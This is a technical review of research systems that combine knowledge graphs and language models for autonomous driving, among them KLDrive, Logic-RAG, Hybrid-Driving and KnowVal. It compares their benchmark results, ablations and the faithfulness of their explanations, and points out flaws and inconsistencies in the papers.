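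Negative lifts explain why the model did not predict the other manoeuvres. In another of the paper's examples, being in the rightmost lane lowers the probability of a right lane change from 0.28 to 0.08. GPT-4 did badly at explaining rejected manoeuvres in the highD scene, but here the explanation comes from the model that made the prediction.

The group also checked the effects with placebo tests. Changing the time to collision with the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" raised the probability of a lane change by 0.451. When the program replaced that variable with random values, the effect shrank to 0.002. This rules out some chance patterns in the data, but it cannot show that the arrows in the causal graph are correct, and Manzour and colleagues say they do not claim to have established real-world causes.

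Prediction on the highD dataset also improved. In the fourth second before the car reached the lane marking, F1 was 89.3%, compared with 76.0% for the January 2025 predictor. It was 95.4% in the third second before the marking, 96.0% in the second and 96.3% in the last.

A car has usually been moving sideways for a while by the time it reaches the lane marking, so a prediction "two seconds ahead" may describe a manoeuvre already under way. In a further experiment, the group therefore measured time back from the moment before sideways motion began. F1 fell to 78.5% in the last second and stayed close to 78% back to five seconds. Removing sideways velocity and acceleration from the inputs barely changed the last-second score, which was 78.1%. Predicting a lane change before the car starts to drift is thus much harder than the figures above 95% suggest, although 78% from traffic context alone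 is still useful.

The causal chains are more faithful than GPT-4's paragraphs because they come from the model that made the prediction, but they simplify how it was made. The prediction uses all 47 variables at once, while each lift measures the effect of changing one variable, compared with an average case. If two variables matter only in combination, neither may show a large lift. So far, the only evidence that the chains are good explanations is a handful of examples. In one, the model predicted a left lane change with 95% probability five seconds before the car reached the lane marking. The chain ran from the speed limit to the car's high speed, then to the much slower vehicle ahead, the time to collision, and the lane change. Every link is plausible, though a driver explaining the change would probably start with the slower vehicle and leave out the speed limit.

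## KLDrive: answering questions about a driving scene by querying a graph

*KLDrive* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) uses a language model to break a question about a traffic scene into small operations. A program then runs them on a graph of the scene and returns the answer. In the Alcalá systems, by contrast, GPT-4 received a finished prediction and wrote a reason for it. KLDrive is meant for analysing recordings, not for driving.

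Most of the evidence comes from the *NuScenes-QA* benchmark (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its scenes come from nuScenes, a set of street recordings made with cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Qian and colleagues turned the existing human annotations of objects in these scenes into scene graphs and wrote 66 question templates. A program filled in the templates and computed the answers, producing about 460,000 question-answer pairs. A short program can therefore answer every question from a correct graph, and a system can fail only if its graph or its program is wrong.

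### Finding the objects

KLDrive runs three existing detectors on each recorded moment. RayDN works from camera images, FocalFormer3D from LiDAR, and IS-Fusion from both. Each returns a list of boxes with a position, a size, a class such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. When Tian and colleagues compared these lists with the human annotations, they found that RayDN had detected 40.98% of the annotated objects, FocalFormer3D 40.18%, and IS-Fusion 77.01%. Together the three detected 88.19%.

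The software merges detections that share a class and roughly agree on position, size and heading. Each merged detection becomes a candidate, and the software records which detectors support it. It then looks for objects that vanished for a moment, perhaps behind a passing bus. If a track has a position p⁻ at an earlier time t⁻ and p⁺ at a later time t⁺, the software fills in the gap at time t along a straight line:

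p = (1 − α) × p⁻ + α × p⁺, where α = (t − t⁻) / (t⁺ − t⁻)

If a pedestrian is detected 10 metres ahead in one frame and 12 metres ahead two frames later, KLDrive places the pedestrian 11 metres ahead in the frame between. The recovered candidate takes the average confidence of its two neighbours. This step needs a later frame, so it works on recordings but not in real time on a moving car.

### Choosing a consistent set

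The pool now contains too many candidates, including duplicates, false detections and conflicting labels. KLDrive chooses among them with an energy function, a formula that gives every possible selection a number, with lower numbers for better selections. Let zᵢ be 1 if the software keeps candidate i and 0 if it drops it:

E = Σ zᵢ keep(i) + Σ zᵢ zⱼ pair(i, j) + Σ zᵢ attr(i) + Σ zᵢ sup(i)

The second sum runs over pairs of candidates, so it counts only when the software keeps both.

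| Term | What it rewards (lowers the energy) | What it penalises (raises the energy) |
|---|---|---|
| keep | high confidence, and support from several detectors | nothing directly, though weak candidates earn little |
| pair | two candidates that fit together with the neighbouring frames | two candidates that look like the same object |
| attr | nothing | a motion state that doesn't fit the measured movement |
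| sup | nothing | too little support from neighbouring frames, or too few detections nearby |

The attr term is −log p(state | movement). If a measured speed of 8 metres per second gives the state "parked" a probability of 0.01 and "moving" a probability of 0.95, the penalties are 4.6 for "parked" and 0.05 for "moving".

An invented example shows why the software has to select candidates jointly. Suppose candidates A and B are both boxes around the same van, and C is a false detection caused by a reflection. Without the pair term, A contributes −2.0, B −1.2 and C +0.5, so A and B both look worth keeping when judged separately. But the pair term adds 1.5 if the software keeps both, which brings the total to −1.7. Keeping A alone gives −2.0, the lowest possible total, so the graph gets one van.

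The sup term carries a risk that the paper doesn't discuss. A person who has just stepped into an empty road has little history in neighbouring frames and few other detections nearby, so the term counts against the kind of object a driver most needs to notice.

Each remaining candidate becomes a node with a position, a class, a motion status and a confidence. Forty objects would have 1,560 ordered pairs, so KLDrive stores no links between nodes and calculates a relation such as "in front of" only when a question needs it. It also builds a new graph for every frame, so its facts have little time to become outdated, unlike those of a robot that remembers where it last saw a cup.

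### The operators and the loop

The language model is Qwen3-7B, an open model that Tian and colleagues used without further training. Its prompt describes the task, the rules and eight operators, and includes a few solved examples.

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Resolve | all objects with a given class and status |
| RelSelect | all objects of a given kind that lie in a given direction from a reference object, nearest first |
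| Intersect | the objects that two sets share |
| Count | the number of objects in a set |
| Exists | "yes" if a set contains anything, otherwise "no" |
| GetType | the class of the object that represents a set |
| GetStatus | the status of the object that represents a set |
| SameStatus | "yes" if the representatives of two sets have the same status |

Like the scene-graph system of Ray and colleagues, KLDrive works in a loop of planning, executing and observing. The model writes one operator call, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next call or stops. Ray and colleagues let their model write any database query, while KLDrive's model must choose from a short list of operators, which prevents many mistakes but limits the questions it can handle. For instance, KLDrive has no operator for questions about the background, such as which parking spaces are free,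 and Qian and colleagues note that their own benchmark leaves out such questions.

### Counting cars in front of a pedestrian

Tian and colleagues illustrate the operators with the question "How many cars are in front of the standing pedestrian?" The example here applies it to an invented scene. Positions are in metres from the automated car, and a negative number in the third column means to the right.

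| Object | Ahead | To the left | Status | Direction from pedestrian 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian 1 | 10 | 4 | standing | |
| pedestrian 2 | 6 | −3 | moving | −120°, back right |
| car 1 | 20 | 6 | parked | 11°, front |
| car 2 | 25 | −2 | moving | −22°, front |
| car 3 | 14 | −6 | moving | −68°, front right |
| car 4 | 2 | 4 | stopped | 180°, back |
| truck 1 | 30 | 5 | parked | 3°, front |

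The benchmark defines "front" by the direction from the reference object to the other object, measured as an angle from the automated car's heading, with anticlockwise positive. The other object is in front if this angle is greater than −30° and at most 30°. The definition ignores which way the pedestrian is facing, although a passenger who asked the question might well have that in mind.

The model needs three calls:

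```
Resolve(pedestrian, standing)           gives {pedestrian 1}
RelSelect({pedestrian 1}, front, car)   gives {car 1, car 2}
Count({car 1, car 2})                   gives 2
```

These lines faithfully explain the answer because they are the calculation that produced it. They also let a reader locate a mistake. If the detectors had missed car 2, the answer would be 1, and the second line would list only car 1. If the model had selected the cars in front of the automated car instead of the pedestrian, the answer would be 3, and the trace would show the wrong reference object. The trace doesn't explain why the model chose those calls, but a reader can judge whether they fit the question.

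Checking only the final number would miss another mistake. Suppose the graph wrongly lists pedestrian 2 as standing. Resolve now returns two people, and the prompt's rule is to use the nearest one, which is pedestrian 2. From pedestrian 2's position, car 1 is at the front left and cars 2 and 3 are in front, so the answer is still 2, but it counts the wrong cars.

### Results

Tian and colleagues chose 39,704 questions from NuScenes-QA, kept a fifth of them for testing, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The strongest competitor was MAPLM, a language model for traffic scenes that they fine-tuned on the benchmark. They also ran KLDrive on a graph built from the human annotations, which shows how well it does when every scene fact is correct. All figures are percentages.

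| Question type | MAPLM | KLDrive, own detectors | KLDrive, correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence ("Are there any buses?") | 79.29 | 74.67 | 88.55 |
| Counting | 18.45 | 64.46 | 78.92 |
| Object ("What is it?") | 60.67 | 54.30 | 80.11 |
| Status ("Is it moving?") | 58.38 | 57.84 | 85.72 |
| Comparison ("Same status?") | 70.55 | 53.23 | 82.01 |
| Overall | 60.17 | 65.04 | 84.49 |

KLDrive leads overall only because of counting questions, where it scores 46 points higher than MAPLM. MAPLM scores higher on the other four question types, with a 17-point lead on comparison. Comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so KLDrive's 53.23% on them is barely better than random guessing.

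Part of MAPLM's advantage may come from the wording of the questions. Qian and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone, without the scene. It scored 79.6% on existence, 66.9% on comparison and 17.2% on counting, and MAPLM's scores are within four points of each. The match is only suggestive because the two papers used different selections of questions, but a fine-tuned model can learn which answers usually go with which phrases. KLDrive's language model had no such training and has to find the objects by querying the graph.

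Some of the weaker baselines look faulty. Tian and colleagues also attached a trained answering network to each detector, and the version with IS-Fusion scored 0.04% on counting and 24.86% overall. Qian and colleagues used the same type of network with an older detector and scored 22.2% on counting and 60.4% overall. The IS-Fusion version did far worse at counting than a system that never receives the scene, so there was probably a fault in its training or output format. These runs are therefore weak evidence of what detectors can do without a graph.

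The second benchmark, GVQA, requires whole-sentence answers, and on it KLDrive is about level with the best competitors. The paper claims the best score on SPICE, a measure that compares the objects and relations in an answer with those in a reference answer. That claim is wrong, because KLDrive scored 42.45 and the same table lists 43.75 for LLaVA, a general image-and-text model. LLaVA scored only 0.38 on another measure, CIDEr, against KLDrive's 3.48, so its higher SPICE score doesn't make it the better system.

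### Separating perception errors from reasoning errors

KLDrive got 34.96% of the answers wrong with its own detectors and 15.51% wrong when given correct scene facts. Wrong scene facts therefore account for about 19 points of the error, and mistakes in choosing or combining the operators account for the other 15 or 16. The split is approximate because a wrong graph sometimes gives the right answer by luck, as with pedestrian 2.

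Correct facts add 26 to 29 points on object, status and comparison questions, but only about 14 on existence and counting questions. Status and comparison questions gain more because the graph must have an object's motion correct as well as its presence. Counting is the only type where correct facts leave more errors (21 points) than they remove.

Even with correct facts, KLDrive miscounted about three times as often on two-step questions as on one-step questions. It correctly answered 85.10% of one-step counting questions, such as "How many cars are there?", but only 54.46% of two-step ones, such as the question about the standing pedestrian, which first requires finding the pedestrian. The combined score of 78.92% implies that about 80% of the counting questions in the test were one-step. The scores that Qian and colleagues report imply that the share in the full benchmark is about half.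 With an even mix, KLDrive would score roughly 70% on counting, still above the 57.5% that the better of their two trained networks reached with correct facts.

Tian and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of reasoning about several objects. A gap in the operator list may also contribute. Many templates refer to "other" objects, as in "How many other cars have the same status as the car behind the standing pedestrian?" In the invented scene, the car behind the pedestrian is car 4, which is stopped. Resolve finds one stopped car, car 4 itself, so Count returns 1 when the right answer is 0. No operator removes an object from a set, so the model would have to detect the error and subtract one.

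Missing objects cause a different problem, because KLDrive can't answer "unknown". If all three detectors miss a cyclist, Exists returns "no". This amounts to the closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the graph as nonexistent, even though one object in eight may be absent. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether models that answer directly from images decline when they lack evidence. They asked each question with and without the necessary camera views, and counted the pair as a success only if the model answered with the views, declined without them and marked the relevant objects correctly. The best untrained model answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when it had the evidence, but succeeded on only 21.55% of the pairs. Training raised one model's success rate to 63.29%,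 so systems can learn to decline. To do so, KLDrive would need an operator for declining and a record of which areas its sensors could not see.

### Removing the components

In one ablation, Tian and colleagues built the graph from the raw detector outputs, without the temporal recovery and the energy function. Accuracy fell from 65.04% to 28.10% overall and from 57.84% to 8.47% on status questions, so the system depends heavily on selecting and cleaning the candidates.

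The other ablations used correct facts. Without the solved examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 84.49% to 71.54%, and without the loop it fell to 62.35%. When the same language model was given the graph and answered directly, counting accuracy fell from 78.92% to 20.71%, although its input contained every fact it needed. A language model can thus miscount correct facts that a program would count easily.

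The paper gives two overall scores for that last test, 53.50% in a table and 44.38% in the text. The table's figure is more likely to be right, because it fits the separate scores for the five question types, and no mix of questions consistent with MAPLM's results would give an average as low as 44.38%. The paper also lists the score for existence questions with correct facts as 88.55% in one table and 85.55% in another. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that the operators help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain by about nine points.

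### What wrong facts cost elsewhere

*Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) reports a similar loss for a robot that searches simulated homes for objects. The robot found the object in 88.8% of 250 searches when given the simulator's own records, but in only 65.2% with realistic perception.

In *GraphPilot* (2025), Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada found that damaging a scene graph did almost no harm to a driving model that had trained with graphs. They wrote the graph into the prompt of LMDrive, a language model that steers a simulated car, and then deleted up to 60% of its nodes and links and mislabelled up to 30%. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. With the damaged graph, a model that had never trained with graphs fell from 44.7 to 41.4, below the 42.9 that it scored with no graph at all. A model that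 had trained with graphs scored 46.9 with an intact graph and 47.3 with a badly damaged one. It scored 48.0 with no graph during the drive, which suggests that it benefited from graphs mainly during training.

Training with graphs evidently improved the driving, but the trained model hardly depended on the graph it was given. This makes the model robust to errors in the graph, but it also means that the graph can't explain what the car did. KLDrive's answers depend directly on its graph, so a wrong node can change an answer and lower accuracy, but a reader can also trace the answer to a node.

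### Speed

On a workstation with a professional graphics card, KLDrive took 1.26 seconds per question on average. Existence questions took 0.71 seconds, and full-sentence answers took 2.95 seconds. On an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robots and vehicles, the average was 57.05 seconds.

A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 17 metres in 1.26 seconds and nearly 800 metres in 57 seconds, so the answers come too late for steering or braking. On the small computer, they are also too slow for conversation with a passenger. KLDrive can still be used on recordings, where a minute per question is acceptable. For example, it could help find out after an incident whether the detectors had registered a pedestrian.

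### Logic-RAG: inference over scene facts

*Logic-RAG* (Kabir, Reza and Billah, 2025), an earlier system, answers road-scene questions by logical inference. Neural networks process ten consecutive video frames and estimate each object's class, distance and movement, which the software writes as logical facts such as Pedestrian(pedestrian01) or DistanceDecreases(vehicle01, vehicle02). Human experts add rules for deriving further facts, for instance that a moving pedestrian is walking. A language model then translates the question into a logical query in a single step, and an inference program tries to prove it from the facts and rules.

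For "Does the white car at the center move at a constant speed?", the query searches for an object that is a car, white, at the centre and satisfies ConstantSpeed. The researchers checked all 645 translations in their main test and found no errors. A commercial model, GPT-4V or Claude 3.5, turns the inference result into a worded reply.

The main test used scenes from CARLA, so that the correct facts were available.

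| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inference on correct facts | 100% |
| Inference on facts from the system's own perception | 82% |
| Commercial models given those facts as sentences, without inference | 69% and 72% |
| Commercial models given only the video | 54% and 57% |

The score stayed at 82% when either commercial model worded the answer. The middle two rows show the effect of inference, since both use the same imperfect facts. The program's answers were 10 to 13 points more accurate than the language models' own. On 100 questions about real driving videos, with newer perception networks, Logic-RAG scored 91%, compared with 71% and 74% for the commercial models alone.

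Given correct facts, Logic-RAG made no errors, while KLDrive had an error rate of 15.51%. Much of the difference is due to the questions. Kabir and colleagues wrote the Logic-RAG questions by hand, and 499 of the 645 concern a single object. The perfect score shows that Logic-RAG's logic covers those questions, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle questions that chain several objects together.

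Logic-RAG also makes a third source of error, bad rules, easy to see. One of its rules says that a vehicle has constant speed if it is neither speeding up nor slowing down. A parked car meets that condition, so the system would confirm that a parked white car "moves at a constant speed", with a valid proof from correct facts. Logic-RAG also defines an object as moving if its displacement is greater than zero, so a tiny measurement error is enough to make a parked car count as moving. Anyone who reads the rules can find and fix such faults, because the experts keep them in a plain text file.

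Both systems ask a language model to translate every question, including easy ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Scene Graphs to Answers*, tried a program first. The program answers a question if the wording fits its rules and only one answer is possible. Otherwise, it passes the question to a language model with retrieved parts of the graph. On 5,916 questions from NuScenes-QA, all with correct scene facts, a larger set of fixed rules scored 61.43% with no language model, GPT-5.4-mini with retrieval scored 75.15%, and the combination scored 80.63%. The score on counting questions rose from 65.45% to 75.65%, and the average time per question fell from 21.68 to 15.11 seconds.

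The score on comparison questions fell from 76.21% to 74.08%, even though the same language model handled them in both set-ups, so chance alone can shift scores by about two points in these tests. The gain on counting is much larger than that. The low score for rules alone is more surprising, because a program wrote the questions from templates and the graph contained no errors. Wang and colleagues attribute it to varied phrasing and to descriptions that fit several objects. They have not yet tested the combination on a graph built by real detectors.

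## Hybrid-Driving: a scenario graph, driving rules and a language model choose the manoeuvre

KLDrive and Logic-RAG answer questions about recorded traffic, while *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to drive a simulated car on a motorway. Once a second, the car can accelerate, keep its speed, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. A knowledge graph estimates the risk of each manoeuvre, hand-written rules remove the unreasonable ones, and GPT-3.5 chooses from the rest.

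### Traffic situations as nodes

Each node of Wang and colleagues' Scenario Evolution Knowledge Graph represents a whole traffic situation. The software considers only the vehicles inside a rectangle around the car. It divides the rectangle into four areas: the lane to the left, the lane to the right, and the parts of the car's own lane ahead of it and behind it. For each area, it finds the shortest time to collision and converts that time to a level.

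| Level | Situation in the area |
|---|---|
| −1 | no vehicle |
| 0 | 4 seconds or more, or the gap isn't closing |
| 1 | 3 to 4 seconds |
| 2 | 2 to 3 seconds |
| 3 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| 4 | under 1 second |

With six levels in each of four areas, there are at most 6⁴ = 1,296 situations, however many vehicles are on the road. If the graph used exact times instead, almost every moment would have its own node, and the same situation would rarely recur.

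The node also stores an overall risk, a weighted average of the levels:

risk = 0.2 × left + 0.3 × behind + 0.3 × ahead + 0.2 × right

Averaging can give an emergency a lower risk score than a less urgent situation. If the car is less than a second from hitting the vehicle ahead and the other three areas are empty, the risk is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. If every area has a vehicle three to four seconds away, the risk is 1.0. The levels also miss the danger from a vehicle driving alongside at the same speed. It never closes the gap, so its area gets level 0, although changing into that lane would cause a crash.

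A link records that a certain action led from one situation to another, and how often. To collect these links, Wang and colleagues let a simulated car choose its actions at random, which produces more dangerous situations than careful driving would. They recorded about 100,000 frames for each traffic setting. That is an average of about 15 examples for each combination of situation and action, but a few situations are much more common in traffic than the rest, so some are hardly recorded at all.

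### One decision, step by step

In an invented scene, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second. The vehicle ahead is 25 metres away and 10 metres per second slower, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, which is level 2. The vehicle behind is keeping pace (level 0). In the left lane, a vehicle 12 metres ahead is 8 metres per second slower, which gives 1.5 seconds and level 3. The right lane is empty (level −1). The overall risk is 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.

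The software finds the matching node and follows its links. The risk of an action is the average risk of the situations it led to, weighted by how often each one followed.

| Action | What followed in the recordings | Risk of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | risk 1.8 four times, risk 2.3 six times | 2.10 |
| Keep speed | risk 1.3 five times, risk 1.7 five times | 1.50 |
| Slow down | risk 0.4 seven times, risk 0.9 three times | 0.55 |
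| Change left | risk 1.6 five times, risk 2.0 five times | 1.80 |
| Change right | risk 0.1 six times, risk 1.3 twice | 0.40 |

The links also give the predicted next situation. After a change to the right, for instance, the likeliest one has a risk of 0.1.

Next, the rules remove some actions. Suppose they forbid accelerating towards a slower vehicle and moving into the occupied left lane. GPT-3.5 then receives a description of the scene, the three remaining actions with their risks, and several example decisions that human experts have refined. It writes its reasoning and a decision, and the simulator carries out the chosen action. If the text is in the wrong format, the software returns it to the model for correction.

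The language model therefore makes the final choice, but only among the options that the rules leave. It doesn't have to follow the risk figures, so it could slow down even though changing right has the lower risk. No rule reviews its choice afterwards. The only check that Wang and colleagues describe at that stage is of the answer's format, which would not by itself stop a correctly formatted answer that names a forbidden action.

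### When the graph has no matching node

The paper describes this case in two ways. According to the caption of its overview figure, the software adds the new situation to the graph and estimates risk only when there is a match. According to the main text, the software always uses the risks of the most similar node and then adds the new situation. The text gives no minimum similarity, so the language model may receive risk figures from a different situation with nothing to indicate this.

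The similarity formula can also rate a dangerous scene and a safe one as identical. It converts the levels −1 to 4 into the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, divides each number by their total so that they add up to one, and compares the results with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The division leaves only the proportions. A road with a single distant vehicle ahead gives the numbers 1, 1, 3, 1 for left, behind, ahead and right. A vehicle ahead that is one to two seconds from a collision, with distant vehicles in the other three areas, gives 3, 3, 9, 3. The proportions are the same, so the formula treats the two scenes as identical. If the graph lacked the dangerous scene, it could supply the risks of the nearly empty road instead.

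Adding the new situation doesn't solve the problem immediately. The next time the situation occurs, the software finds an exact match, but that node has links only for the actions the car has already taken there. For any other action, the risk formula divides zero by zero.

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system with an explicit procedure for unfamiliar scenes. It records risk in a grid of 15 cells with four levels each, which allows more than a billion patterns, so exact matches are much rarer than with 1,296 nodes. When the danger is high and a stored pattern matches exactly, the system repeats the stored action without calling the language model. Otherwise it looks for a partial pattern, such as danger ahead, which narrows the model's options. If it finds none, the model decides from the current risk values alone.

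A stored situation can resemble the present one without applying to it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, measured this using a graph of driving risks. When they retrieved risk rules by similarity, only 4% to 13% applied to the scene, judged by whether a symbolic reasoner could derive a risk from them. The reasoner then checked every rule against the detected objects, and the driving model received only the derived risks. The planning score, which combines safety, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving, was 61.55 with no risk information, 62.88 with the best retrieval method and 64.18 with checked risks. The gains are small, but most of the gain from checking over retrieval came from fewer at-fault collisions.

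### Driving experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Hybrid-Driving in highway-env, a simplified motorway simulator that supplies the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the results include no perception errors. They ran each setting 40 times and counted a run as a success if the car made 30 decisions without a collision.

| Setting | GPT-3.5 alone | With graph | With rules | With both |
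|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| 5 lanes, density 3 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 50.0% in one place, but its charts show 45.0%, which matches the differences it reports from other systems.

The graph adds 30 to 42.5 points when the rules are in place, but only 7.5 to 10 points without them, or three or four more successful runs out of 40. Wang and colleagues explain that the rules prevent common collisions and the graph guides the choice in situations that the rules don't cover. The averaging problem may also contribute, since the graph can give an action a low risk even when a collision is imminent, and the rules may remove many of those actions before they reach the model.

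The ablation does not include a program that simply takes the permitted action with the lowest risk. Without this comparison, the results cannot show whether the language model contributes anything beyond the graph and the rules.

Wang and colleagues also report that average risk during driving in the four-lane setting fell from 1.81 with GPT-3.5 alone to 0.44 with the full system. The model gets instructions from the graph to keep this same quantity low, so the drop is weak evidence of safety. In the densest traffic, the graph alone reduced average risk to 1.42 and the rules alone reduced it to 1.79, yet both completed 15% of runs.

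The baselines are GRAD, a driving program trained by trial and error over 600,000 simulated episodes, and *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023). DiLu stores descriptions of past scenes with the reasoning that suited them, and gives GPT-3.5 those most similar to the current scene. Both baselines learned only from four-lane traffic, so the fair comparison in five lanes is with a version of Hybrid-Driving whose graph was also built from four-lane traffic.

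| Setting | GRAD | DiLu | Hybrid-Driving, 4-lane graph | Hybrid-Driving, graph for the setting | RESPOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 69% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 47% | 65% | 70% | 72.5% | 80% |
| 5 lanes, density 3 | 10% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 70% |

Hybrid-Driving leads DiLu by 10 points in four lanes and by 5 points in each five-lane setting. With 40 runs, a result of 80% is consistent with a true rate from about 65% to 90%, so the lead could be due to chance. The lead over GRAD in the densest traffic is much more convincing. Using the four-lane graph in five lanes led to only one or two fewer successful runs out of 40, which suggests that the coarse levels transfer well between similar roads. RESPOND's scores are higher, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, so its memory design may not explain all of the difference.

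None of these success rates takes speed into account, and a car that drives slowly avoids many collisions. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, examined this problem in highway-env's merging scenario, with 100 runs per set-up. GPT-4o-mini avoided a collision in 51% of runs without any memory. Their version of DiLu's memory raised that to 67% with one of ten batches of stored experience, but the other nine gave worse results than no memory. With irrelevant filler text, the model avoided a collision in 80% of runs. With a single line telling it to drive defensively and slow down when uncertain, it did so in 98%, the same as a script that always slows down.

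Jia and Li didn't test Hybrid-Driving, whose graph draws on far more driving than their batches of eight episodes, but their controls would be useful for it. If a list of meaningless text worked as well as the risk list, the graph's facts would not be the cause of the improvement. The average speed would show whether the system avoids crashes by driving very slowly. In a smaller test of ten runs each, every set-up Jia and Li tried with the larger model Llama 3.3 70B avoided a collision in at least 90% of merges, so a newer model might gain much less from the graph than GPT-3.5 did.

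### The Beijing Institute of Technology system

*Vehicle Decision-Making System Based on Knowledge Graph and Large Model* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Beijing Institute of Technology that uses rules to propose actions instead of removing them. The system's graph combines facts that experts entered in advance with changing data about vehicles and their surroundings from the CARLA simulator. Rules written in the query language Cypher quickly produce candidate decisions. A language model then retrieves relevant knowledge, reasons step by step, improves the decision and writes an explanation.

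In simulated city traffic, the graph's decisions were over 95% accurate and took less than 60 milliseconds on average. Both figures are for the graph and its rules, not the language model. The model is probably much slower, since DiLu needed 5 to 10 seconds per decision.

Wu and colleagues also tested the combination off-road. According to the Chinese abstract of *基于知识图谱和大模型的车辆决策系统*, they used a real vehicle. The combination was more accurate in this test than either the graph or the language model alone. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement, so it is unclear how much the language model added to an already accurate graph.

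### Whether the stated reason fixed the action

Suppose that in the invented scene a vehicle also blocks the right lane, another is approaching quickly from behind, and the rules leave only "keep speed". GPT-3.5 might write that it is keeping its speed because the traffic behind is close. The traffic may be close, but the car would have kept its speed whatever the model wrote. A faithful explanation would name the rules that removed the other four actions. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the rules left a single action, so their results don't show how many decisions the rules alone determined.

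When several actions remain, the model chooses one, and it writes its reasoning before its decision. The reasoning could therefore influence the choice, but studies of other driving models, which plan a path from camera images, give reason to doubt that it does. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that training such models without written reasoning hardly changed their planning scores, while removing data about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports similarly small changes when models skip their reasoning before planning.

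*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares what driving models write with where they steer. Alpamayo-1.5 followed its own stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. But deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved its planned path further than rewriting the reasoning to state a different decision. Text and action can therefore agree even when the text did not cause the action.

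GPT-3.5 has an easier task in Hybrid-Driving, choosing from a short list, and its reasoning may matter more. Swapping the risk figures of two permitted actions and running the model again would show whether it uses those figures. The rest of the decision needs no such test, because the software could print a faithful record of the actions that the rules removed, the rule that removed each one, and the past situations behind each risk figure. The Beijing system would need a similar record of the candidate decision that its rules proposed, because its language model can change the decision and then writes the explanation.

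## KnowVal: retrieving traffic law and ethical norms to choose a trajectory

Hybrid-Driving relies on rules that engineers wrote for a simulated motorway. A car on public roads has to follow hundreds of legal provisions, and considerate drivers also follow norms that the law may not mention, such as not splashing people on the pavement. *KnowVal* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, puts both into one knowledge graph and uses it to choose among trajectories that a neural network proposes. The system records each decision as a list of rules, with a score for how well the chosen trajectory follows each one, but it doesn't explain the decision in words.

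### From the statute book to a graph

The graph combines traffic laws, advice from interviews with drivers, ethical guidelines, and principles of defensive driving that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from instructional videos. Laws are already divided into chapters, sections and articles, and Xia and colleagues arranged the other material the same way. Each source becomes a tree with headings as branches and single clauses, stored word for word, as leaves.

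A language model then extracts the signs, road users, manoeuvres and road conditions that each clause mentions. Each of these items becomes a node linked to every clause that mentions it, so a law about yielding and an ethical norm about puddles are connected through the node "pedestrians". The graph has 1,324 nodes and 2,785 links.

These links make the graph a good index, but they don't express what the law requires. The language model describes each link in free text, without fixed relations such as "forbids" that a symbolic reasoner could use. *An Ontology-Guided Multi-Anchor Graph Retrieval Framework for Traffic Legal Liability Determination* (2026) describes a graph closer to legal reasoning. It organizes 527 Chinese provisions along six legal dimensions, because the penalty depends on the violation, and liability depends on the scene, the violation and the parties. The system answers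 questions about who is liable but does not drive a vehicle.

Xia and colleagues argue that retrieving only original clauses removes any risk that a language model distorts them. This is true of the laws, but Gemini wrote the text for the driving videos, so any mistakes it made are now stored as rules.

### How a scene retrieves its rules

KnowVal uses standard detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and drivable road, an open-ended detector to find unusual objects such as standing water, and a vision-language model to judge general conditions, such as whether it is night or the car is in a tunnel. A program with fixed templates turns the results into text. In the paper's example, the text lists a pedestrian 2.8 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to the right, a puddle 0.6 metres ahead, and two cars more than 30 metres away. It also records that it is daytime and that the car is not on a bridge.

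Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, extracts keywords from this text, including broad themes ("scene analysis") and specific things ("pedestrians"). The software finds the matching nodes and links, adds closely connected neighbours, and discards everything except the original clauses and headings. It keeps the 16 most relevant entries in order, but Xia and colleagues don't give the ranking formula.

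The order matters because each entry counts 0.7 times as much as the one above it in the final score. The table shows the ten entries printed for the puddle scene and the weights this factor gives them if the figure lists them in ranked order.

| Rank | Retrieved entry | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go slowly through puddles so as not to splash others | 30.1% |
| 2 | Slow down for pedestrians and cyclists where there are puddles, mud or gravel | 21.1% |
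| 3 | Keep out of the emergency lane | 14.7% |
| 4 | Obey traffic police over signals | 10.3% |
| 5 | Heading: icy and snowy roads | 7.2% |
| 6 | Follow existing ruts | 5.1% |
| 7 | Heading: respecting pedestrians | 3.5% |
| 8 | Know your vehicle and read its manual | 2.5% |
| 9 | Heading: yielding to pedestrians and non-motorized traffic | 1.7% |
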